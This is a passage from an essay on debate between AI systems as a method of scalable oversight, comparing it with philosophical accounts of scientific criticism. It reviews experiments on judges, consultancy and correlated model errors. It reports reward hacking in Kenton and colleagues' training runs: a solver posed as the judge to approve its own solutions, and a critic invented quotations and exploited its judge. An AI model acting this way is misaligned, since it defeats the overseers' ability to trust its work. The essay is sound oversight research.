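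The second claim also assumes that debaters can put what they know into arguments. Irving worried about this in 2019. Debaters would need about 33 steps to establish the average height of the world's population by repeatedly splitting it in half. His remedy for this case was to pick a person at random and penalise the debater by the square of the difference between its estimate and that person's height, since on average a debater then does best by stating the true mean. But he had no settled remedy for a system that has studied a lot of weather data and has a sense that it will rain tomorrow.

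The last two claims limit where debate can be used. Suppose sabotaging a research project takes fifty bad actions, and the system takes a thousand actions in each run with an error rate of 1 per cent. It will take about ten bad actions per run, which is too few to sabotage the project. But five runs would supply fifty, so the data centre has to prevent one run from building on another. If a single bad action could cause a disaster, continued training would come too late to prevent it.

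UK AISI would also put the final report through several debates and use it only if it passed them all. If a false report has a one in ten chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, it has a one in a thousand chance of passing three. But if it passes because of a mistake every judge makes, the second and third debates add nothing. UK AISI concludes the argument is not very strong with present techniques, but hopes research can strengthen it.

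### Where the idea came from

Irving and colleagues came up with the idea of debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano. In amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Irving said in the podcast that he had discussed amplification at length with Christiano and worried that it would be inefficient. He had also imagined training one model to explain an answer, another to explain the explanation, and so on, which seemed to add endless complexity.

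The idea for a solution came from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. If each explainer had to find flaws in what the previous one said, the series became a contest between two players, and AlphaGo had shown that machine learning was good at such contests.

The mathematics of debate comes from complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the study of arguments between competing provers to work by Chandra and others in 1981 and by Feige and Kilian in 1997. The newest protocols still draw on this field. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, cites research on the complexity of Boolean functions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a task into manageable pieces, as in amplification.

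The 2018 paper cites no work by Hull, Longino or Popper. The human precedents it mentions are legal argument, which it presents as a useful analogy, and competitive debating, whose scoring rules it rejects. In the podcast, Irving did invoke the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium, roughly the judgement a person would reach after considering every relevant argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) also uses this idea. It mentions peer review too, but only as one of several ways to improve human judges.

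Samuel Bowman, who studied debate at New York University and Anthropic, discussed the comparison with science in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023). A listener thought that scientists get at the truth through peer review, where authors defend what they believe. Bowman replied that nobody can assume an AI system believes what it argues for. He thought a criminal trial was the closer model, since everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect.

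Debate between AI systems resembles Hull's and Longino's accounts of science, but these sources do not show that it borrowed from either. The closest documented link is indirect, since Zhang and colleagues cite Mercier and Sperber's work on reasoning to support a design with only one AI system. Evidence about scientists does not automatically apply to AI systems, but the conditions for group objectivity still suggest what to look for in their debates.

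### Debate and the conditions for group objectivity

The table compares debate in its 2018 form with conditions drawn from Hull's mechanism and from Longino's norms for criticism.

| Condition | In a scientific community | In debate | Does debate meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | Rivals earn credit when they expose an error | One side's gain is the other's loss | Yes, by design |
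| Public record | Anyone can read papers and published criticism | The judge sees every statement but not how the debaters reached it | Partly |
| Differing biases | Critics come from rival groups or have different values | Both debaters may be copies of one model | Doubtful |
| Reliance on one another's results | A false result can ruin another laboratory's project | Neither debater builds on the other's answer | No |
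| Empirical test | Scientists can run new experiments | The judge can check a fact or a short calculation | Partly |
| Uptake | Beliefs change in response to good criticism | Training changes the debaters after each verdict, right or wrong | Partly |
| Equality | Authority depends on qualification and argument | Debaters get equal turns, but the judge alone decides | Partly |
| Time | Criticism can continue for decades | The debate ends after a set number of statements | No |

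An important advantage of debate over science is that a debater always has a motive to look for errors, because it is rewarded only for beating its opponent. Every answer in training can therefore face a critic. Laboratories often leave checking to one another until an error ruins one of their own projects, and most published findings never face a critic.

In debate, however, this motive depends on the judge, whereas Ferrer's screening test failed regardless of what anyone thought of Marsh's work. A debater who exposes a real error earns a reward only if the judge recognises it, and one who invents an error earns a reward if she believes it. The world affects the outcome only through the facts she checks. Uptake of criticism has the same weakness, because although training makes debaters respond to criticism far more readily than authors do, they learn whatever persuaded the judge.

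The condition that debaters have different biases conflicts with the aim of matching them evenly. Irving and colleagues want an even match because a much stronger system could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. The easiest way to match debaters is to use the same model for both sides. But a copy probably has the same blind spots, so it may not challenge assumptions they share. A listener at Bowman's talk asked what would happen if both systems were confidently wrong because neither had the right theory. Bowman replied that the judge must then verify the evidence and logic herself, and that a successful case would often have to be close to a proof.

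In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, and Irving and colleagues hope that well-trained debaters would usually agree. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, which makes at least one debater a devil's advocate, whose objections people can easily discount. This matters a good deal if the judge has to rely on how convincing the debaters sound, but less if she can check each objection herself.

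### One judge in place of a community

In science, no single person decides whether a claim is true. If referees miss a mistake, rivals, other laboratories or students with no stake in the dispute may still catch it. In a debate between AI systems, one judge replaces all of them. A debater can also learn during training exactly what persuades that judge, whereas a scientist has to convince readers she has never met.

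Irving and colleagues recognized that if a debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, its opponent may be unable to change her mind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who is willing to correct her biases when someone points them out will reach better verdicts than she could alone, but one who welcomes arguments that flatter her biases will reach worse verdicts, because the debaters will learn to supply such arguments. The paper also suggests, only as an intuition, that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails.

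Developers could use a panel of judges. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and they err independently, a majority of eleven will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 25 per cent of the time. Voting also can't correct an assumption that all the judges share. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that judges who discuss a question might do better than those who only vote. Discussion is closer to mutual checking, since one judge could ask another why she believed a statement that neither debater had challenged.

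Bowman hopes that heavy training would correct judges' blind spots, because they would keep losing points for the same mistake until they learned to avoid it. He concedes that debate would fail if some flaws in human reasoning could not be corrected, but he suspects that such flaws would also undermine science and democracy. This comparison understates the risk to debate, because science can survive readers with permanent blind spots as long as other readers have different ones and can reopen the question later. A judge who decides alone has no colleague to notice what she missed, and training will have rewarded the debater for exploiting her blind spot.

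## What experiments with AI debate have found

A debater that has learned a judge's blind spots can win with a false answer. Theory alone cannot establish how often this will happen, so researchers stage debates about questions whose answers they already know and count how often the judge chooses correctly.

### Judges, debaters and consultants

Debate is useful only if the debaters know something the judge does not. The first experimenters let the debaters read a long story and hid it from the judge. Later ones mostly show the judge the whole problem but choose a less capable judge, either a person without the relevant expertise or a smaller language model. This is a harder test because a debater can win an argument about a hidden story by quoting the decisive sentence, whereas a dispute about quantum chemistry may not have one.

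A judge might have known the answer anyway, so researchers also measure how often she is right without help. Their other comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. This resembles asking a chatbot a question and getting a confident reply.

In the usual form of consultancy, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. A judge who believes whatever she hears will then be right 50 per cent of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right in 80 per cent of cases, the same judge would be right 80 per cent of the time. Assigning the answers therefore handicaps consultancy, which may explain some of debate's reported advantage.

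Whether this is unfair depends on the question. To test whether debate would improve on asking a mostly truthful system, researchers should let the consultant choose which answer to defend, an arrangement called open consultancy. But a deceptive system would not always defend the answer it knew to be true, and assigning the answer at least shows how judges cope with a capable advocate of a false one.

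### The first experiments

The earliest results were disappointing. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave human judges arguments for opposing answers to questions about long passages. Debates of one or two turns did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used longer debates between people who had read a story. The judges, who could see only the passages that the debaters quoted, chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in these consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to bring up. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

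Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of hidden story. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with a debate and 60 per cent without one, and language-model judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, by contrast, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

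*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) then tested weaker models as judges on mathematics, programming, logic, questions about images, and questions about passages hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Judges also did better with debate than alone on the hidden passages, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Much of the early success therefore came from giving the judge missing facts, which a good search engine might also have done.

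### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges often have opinions before the debate begins. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy. Their judgments were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate. The benefit was about fifteen points for people with mainstream beliefs and only about five for sceptics, who had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

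Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less heated subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Someone who thinks no such airliner ever existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather than an existing market. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers in three turns of up to a hundred words each.

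People who read a debate were right 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand and 57.6 per cent afterwards. People who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. But the debate group happened to start much lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but with about a hundred people in each condition, a gap that size could easily be luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate improves people's accuracy than that it does so more than consultancy.

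Carro and colleagues also tested panels of human judges. Groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent when confident members' votes counted for more. When judges instead talked the question over for a few minutes, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent after. This counts slightly against the hope that judges who question one another will do better than judges who only vote.

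Debate was much less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, which may have been chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the subject. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 per cent of the time before the debates and 8 per cent after. It seems to have used the debate to find support for the belief it was given. But instructing a model to hold a belief is a crude imitation of a person who has one, and other models given the same kind of instruction mostly improved.

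### How far behind can the judge be?

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, one of which was debate. They expressed the difference in ability in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. In chess, the weaker player can expect to score about 9 per cent at a gap of 400 points. At that gap, oversight succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate, compared with between 9 and 14 per cent in the other games. All the rates fell as the overseen model became stronger.

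A single rating doesn't show which ability matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same family of models, including Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Another, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with.

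Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs and made no difference to the other two. It helped mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through that one input without understanding every line of the code.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better, and the judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues sampled correct verdicts from one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B. It had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the verdicts from consultancies, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those from debates, where it summarized the critic's opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the weaker critics and less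 diligent judges were in the same pairs, so the experiment cannot show which problem mattered more.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions however common each is. This was a good choice because the Opus judge agreed with its consultant every time, and would have been 60.8 per cent accurate merely because the consultant was right that often. A commenter on their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), worried that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage. They replied with plain accuracy figures, which put debate ahead of consultancy by 11 points for the Opus and Gemini pairs and 8 points for the larger Qwen pair on programming.

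The update added mathematics, where the gains from debate were smaller and depended more on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with full consultancy, but no better than when given only the proposed solution. Debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's speeches had led the judge into mistakes.

The results also give reason to doubt that the successful judges were checking the critic's claims. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge classified about 88 per cent of solutions correctly when the critic was right and 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is due to harder questions, since critics err more on those, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's opinion without checking it.

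The same commenter objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. The objection is fair if the question is whether debate can contain a dishonest system. But a scientist's dissent is valuable because the scientist is free to agree, as the experiments with devil's advocates suggested, and a judge learns nothing from the objections of a critic that objects to everything.

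### What happens when debaters train

None of the debaters described so far had learned from repeated verdicts, except Khan's, which the experimenters improved by picking the most persuasive of several drafts. The original proposal was to train the debaters on the judge's decisions, which gives them far more chances to find her weaknesses. Exploiting such weaknesses to earn reward without doing the task well is called reward hacking.

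Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.) In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgements that accepted the solution, and the critic received the rest, so if six accepted it, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure progress.

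Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the judge's voice approving her own solution. Before a third of the training was over, she was posing as the judge or as Bob about 90 per cent of the time. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse. As the judge came to accept unjustified steps, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 in the baseline. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The gain is modest, and it comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse after the peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The experiments used mathematics as a stand-in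 for tasks that have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give the example of writing code that is easy to maintain and also passes its tests.

Debate did not work without restrictions. In early trials, Bob's criticisms grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won almost every time whether or not Alice was right. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, which also prevents him from fully explaining a subtle error. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do. In a concurrent project they describe, solutions became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic had learned to exploit it.

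Bob's instructions made little difference to how he ended up behaving. One version told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But only attacks earned a reward, and by the end he rarely conceded anything and quibbled over ambiguous wording, just as he did when told to attack. The incentives could also improve conduct. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she soon learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Hull would have expected both results, because he thought appeals to the common good were never enough by themselves.

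A rebuttal from Alice helped when the researchers made the judge very weak by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, Bob began inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could respond, her accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but their critics had not been trained to win and had less incentive to bluff. Rebuttals are probably worth adding mainly where critics have learned to make things up.

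In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for the truth. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well when that was the whole task, but improved only slowly when the task was to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. In Longino's terms, the criticism was sound but its uptake was poor.

### Collaboration in place of contest

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose replacing debate with collaboration. Two AI consultants answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies the point their disagreement depends on (the "crux"), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns before a judge reads the exchange and decides. In the debate condition, each consultant had to defend its first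 answer to the end.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly from the sciences and other specialist subjects. They kept only the questions that exactly one consultant initially answered correctly, so choosing at random between the two answers would score 50 per cent. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

They report that their method improves accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average and by as much as 27.5 per cent. These are percentage points, and the baseline is debate. On average the judge's accuracy rose from 49.2 to 62.1 per cent, which in relative terms is an increase of about a quarter. The largest gain, from 46.8 to 74.3, came from one pair of consultants and one judge on one set of questions. Other baselines are less flattering:

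| Accuracy (per cent) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate did no better than a coin flip and worse than letting the judge read two independent arguments, so for these judges the contest itself was harmful. Collaboration beat the independent arguments by five points on average, but all of that gain came from the pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. With the other pair, collaboration did slightly worse than the independent arguments. Always taking the stronger consultant's first answer would have beaten collaboration on average, although in practice one may not know which consultant is stronger.

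The judge contributed very little to these results. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then endorsed their answer 605 times out of 607. Suppose the consultants end up agreeing on the right answer in a share *c* of cases and on the wrong one in a share *w*, and still disagree in a share *d*. If the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute with probability *q*, then

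accuracy ≈ c + qd.

Debaters never settle their disputes, so the accuracy of debate is just *q*. If *q* is the same under both methods, collaboration is more accurate whenever *c*/(*c* + *w*), the share of settled disputes that the consultants settle correctly, is greater than *q*. A judge who finds the questions too hard has a *q* of about one half, which is easy to beat. Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges who heard GPT-4o and Claude by ability, adding GPT-4 as a stronger judge. Collaboration led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points with the others.

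Consultants can also talk each other out of the right answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude started with the right answer in 64 per cent of its disagreements with GPT-4o, but after the discussion the judges were right only about 38 per cent of the time. Since the judges nearly always accepted the consultants' consensus, most of these discussions must have ended in agreement on the wrong answer. GPT-4o usually changed its answer when given the chance, whether it had been right or wrong. Carro and colleagues found something similar when they forced panels of three AI judges to reach a consensus. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. The loss came mainly from panels in which two of the three judges held the true belief about the subject, where accuracy fell from 93 to 82 per cent.

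These results count against persuasion contests, at least before a weak judge, but much less against adversarial scrutiny, because disagreement resolution keeps most of that scrutiny. The consultants begin with a sincere disagreement, each examines the other's case, and either can change its answer in response, which Longino would call uptake. The method removes the duty to keep defending an answer after losing the argument. It resembles the adversarial collaborations in which scientists agree on what would settle their dispute, although the scientists ran a new test and the consultants could only reread each other's arguments.

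The method drops a condition Hull thought essential, that critics gain when they expose an error. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly, and they say that a dishonest model would defeat both debate and collaboration. Collaboration could well be more vulnerable. A deceptive consultant only has to persuade its partner, and if the partner agrees as readily as GPT-4o, the judge will see two experts who agree. In a debate, the judge would at least know that one of them objected. Nobody has tested this, or yet trained models by disagreement resolution to see what they would learn.

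### Persuasive machines and the judge who hears both sides

In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is alarming for consultancy, in which the judge hears only one AI system. If that system can outdo professionals at changing people's minds, the judge is badly placed to resist it when it is wrong.

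Making speakers more persuasive may not make a judge who hears both sides any less accurate. Suppose a skilled speaker can multiply the odds that a listener believes a false claim by four, and a true claim by six because true claims are easier to support. A listener who starts at even odds will believe a lone liar 80 per cent of the time. If an equally skilled opponent argues for the truth, the odds in its favour are six to four, and the listener will be right 60 per cent of the time. If both multipliers double, the lone liar will succeed 89 per cent of the time, but a listener who hears both sides will still be right 60 per cent of the time.

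This arithmetic assumes that extra skill helps the true side and the false side equally. The experiments with hidden stories suggest that it can help the true side more, since judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Extra skill can also favor whichever debater has the easier role. Bob's judge heard both sides, but Bob still persuaded it to reject nearly everything before the researchers limited his words.

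A donation to charity also does not show whether the donor has learned anything true, so Hackenburg's results cannot settle whether debate helps a judge find the right answer. But they do matter for choosing who should debate. If an AI system is more persuasive than a champion human debater, a human expert who argues against one before a lay judge may lose even when she is right. The opposing case would probably have to come from another AI system, and the judge would depend on that system being able to detect the first system's error and having an incentive to point it out.

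## Whether AI models can act as independent critics

An AI critic can expose another system's error only if it does not make the same error. Hull and Longino both required critics with different biases. Hull expected these to come from rivalry, and Longino expected them to come from differences in values. AI companies are rivals, but they train their models on much of the same text, so one company's model may have learned the same mistakes as another's.

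### How often models are wrong together

In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

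Two models that are usually right will often agree even if their errors are unrelated, and a good measure has to allow for this. Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed one the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. In simplified form it is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and e is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. They should agree on about 65 per cent by chance, so if they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is 0.42. Zero would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical answers. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

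Part of that trend could come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong on three questions in a hundred, good models will tend to agree on the true answers, and these will count as shared mistakes. Those three questions make up a small part of the errors of a model that misses forty, but nearly a third of the errors of one that misses ten. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, but it is a reason to measure today's models rather than extend the curve to them.

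Correlated errors severely limit what a panel of models can add. By a standard formula, averaging n estimates whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and however many models are added, they are never worth more than two independent ones.

Goel and colleagues also used models as judges of other models' answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One possible reason is that a judge that has learned a false belief about a drug will mark the same belief as correct in another model's answer. In a debate, a model acting as judge may therefore share the debaters' blind spots.

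Models differ in what they are good at. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 203 tasks from the life sciences. In 79 tasks, the model received a real dataset, with no hint in the instructions of whether it contained a planted defect. Another 102 tested whether the model could carry out an analysis without falling into a trap. In one of these, it had to find the broad stretches of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The software's default setting, which suits narrow stretches, ran without any warning and returned a result that looked complete but was too small.

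The models earned perfect scores in 60.8 per cent of the attempts at the data tasks and 34.2 per cent of those at the analyses. Some lost marks by rejecting sound data. Others identified a problem but left it out of their conclusions, which is a failure of uptake within a single system. GPT-6 Astra had the best average on the data tasks and Claude Opus 5 on the analyses, while GLM-5.3 scored 100 in one combination of field and task but 3.5 in another. These differences give some support for combining models, but they do not show that the models' errors are independent, because the stronger model may find every problem the weaker one finds, and others besides.

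### Copies that talk to one another

The cheapest panel consists of several copies of one model. The copies can give different answers because a model produces text partly by chance. Taking a vote cancels out some of the chance errors, but not the errors the model learned in training, which all the copies share.

Early experiments suggested that copies of a model did even better if they debated their answers. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues had three copies read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and the copies did better at arithmetic than a majority vote. In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues measured the effects of voting and debate separately in *Debate or Vote*. Across seven sets of test questions, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to debate.

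Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which discussion leaves each copy's expected confidence in the right answer unchanged from one round to the next. For example, suppose five copies choose between two answers, and each is independently right with probability 0.6. A majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. If each copy instead keeps adopting the answer of another copy chosen at random until all five agree, their consensus is right only 60 per cent of the time, because copies in a correct majority sometimes switch to the wrong answer.

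Discussion beats the vote if good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones. If two copies with the right answer could convince the other three half the time, and correct majorities never gave way, the group would be right about 80 per cent of the time. A correct minority can probably persuade the others in arithmetic, because a copy can follow another's working and see where its own went wrong. The students who solved Wason's card puzzle in groups had the same advantage. On questions where nobody can recognise the right answer, copies tend to move towards the majority view, as Carro's panels of AI judges did when they had to reach a consensus. If all five copies start with the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to discuss.

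### Four properties of a useful exchange

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose that an exchange between AI systems has evaluative force only if it has four properties:

- Role separation: the proponent and the critic work in separate contexts, so they are not two voices in one stream of text.
- Objective opposition: the critic succeeds by finding faults and not by reaching agreement.
- Epistemic diversity: the two sides start with different beliefs or read the evidence differently.
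- External adjudication: something other than the disputants' own consensus settles the verdict, such as a judge, a record of evidence or a program that checks proofs.

According to Chang and Chang, methods with none of these properties fail to correct their own errors, and panels of a single model, which have only the first, agree early. They also regard models from different companies as strongly correlated, so they give little weight to consensus without new evidence. They cite a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which shows that people who start with the same beliefs, and whose opinions are common knowledge between them, must hold the same opinions. If two copies of a model were bound to agree anyway, an observer learns very little from their agreement.

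The main example is the claim that schools should fund music lessons because children who take them do better at mathematics. A model asked about this will probably agree and elaborate, since so many people have written that music makes children cleverer. A copy told to find faults is more likely to point out that richer families pay for music lessons and also have children who do well at mathematics. The model had already learned about family income, and the assigned role led it to use that knowledge.

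The example is persuasive about neglected knowledge, but it does not fully supply the third property. A critic told to oppose is a devil's advocate, and it can draw only on what the model has learned. Chang and Chang accept a related limit, arguing that debate cannot turn a correlation into proof of causation unless the debaters add evidence or assumptions. The proposal is also still a design, and they leave testing a working system to later research.

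Longino's norms overlap only partly with these properties. She could take role separation for granted, because two scientists are already separate people. None of her norms requires critics to want to find faults, so the second property is closer to Hull. The third is nearest to her concern, although she also asks whether a community has shut out people with a relevant perspective, which a pair of models cannot do. The biggest difference is over adjudication. Chang and Chang want a standard outside the dispute, while Longino's standards belong to the community and are themselves open to criticism. A proof-checking program can reliably check whether a step follows, but it cannot assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

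The four properties do not include uptake, so a debate could have all of them and change nothing. Elsewhere in their scheme, Chang and Chang address uptake with a rule that an AI system may not store a memory or act on a plan until it has recorded the claim, the evidence and the verdict.

The hypothesis tasks in *DISCERN* come fairly close to meeting all four of Longino's conditions. Models from three companies criticised each hypothesis over three rounds, and its author replied. Another model then applied a fixed set of criteria without counting the critics' votes, and the researchers reviewed the result. Only 0.6 per cent of attempts earned full marks. But the study did not score the same hypotheses without the critics, so it cannot show how much they helped.

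### What a model stands to lose

A scientist knows before she publishes that she will lose standing if somebody finds an error in her work. A model's only incentive is the reward its developers set, which training adjusts the model to earn more of. Once training ends, a mistake that readers discover has no consequences for the model unless the developers train it again.

Reward might still shape a model's behaviour as credit shapes a scientist's. Hull's mechanism needs scientists to act as though errors will harm their interests, whether or not they feel ashamed. The solver trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, because wrong answers lost it reward. Developers can also reward what journals neglect, such as a successful replication or an honest report that a proof has failed, and can penalise an error within minutes of finding it. A model also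 has no students to protect and no celebrated paper to defend, whereas Jensen had a good deal to lose by exposing Burt.

One argument against AI models as independent critics is that their reward comes from whichever judge the developer has chosen, while scientists get credit from many people who use their results for their own purposes. Chang and Chang object that outcome rewards show which answer the evaluator accepted, but not why it was right or which hidden assumption failed. In the worst case, the model learns to satisfy the evaluator. They add that training on people's preferences teaches models to agree with users, which prepares them poorly to be critics.

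Developers could try to imitate credit by withholding the reward until other people had used the result. But Ferrer needed a year to discover that Marsh's assay was misleading, and training requires many verdicts quickly. Credit also builds a reputation, which readers can use to judge how far to trust a scientist's next paper. A model's record is less informative because the developer may replace the model within months.

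I think the objections hold wherever a judge's opinion is the only test. Where a program crashes or a proof-checker rejects a step, reward can depend on the error itself, and this may well work better than credit. The company behind the model does have a reputation to lose, though, and mathematicians have recently been able to see how much that protects them.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. OpenAI began training that model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. They came from roughly 4,000 problems, and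 the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more. OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public, so critics can see what changed.

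About 42 per cent of the main results come with a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a lower figure, 162 of the 722 manuscripts, but the two are compatible because many manuscripts are companions to a main result. OpenAI had been stricter in August, when it released solutions to ten old problems. According to Quartz (2026), all ten had Lean proofs with no steps left as placeholders.

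Lean is almost an ideal critic in one respect, because its checks don't depend on which steps look plausible to the model. But it does not check whether a result is new or important, or whether the formal proof matches the written paper. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the proof and paper did not match in OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says that its models may have found two proofs.

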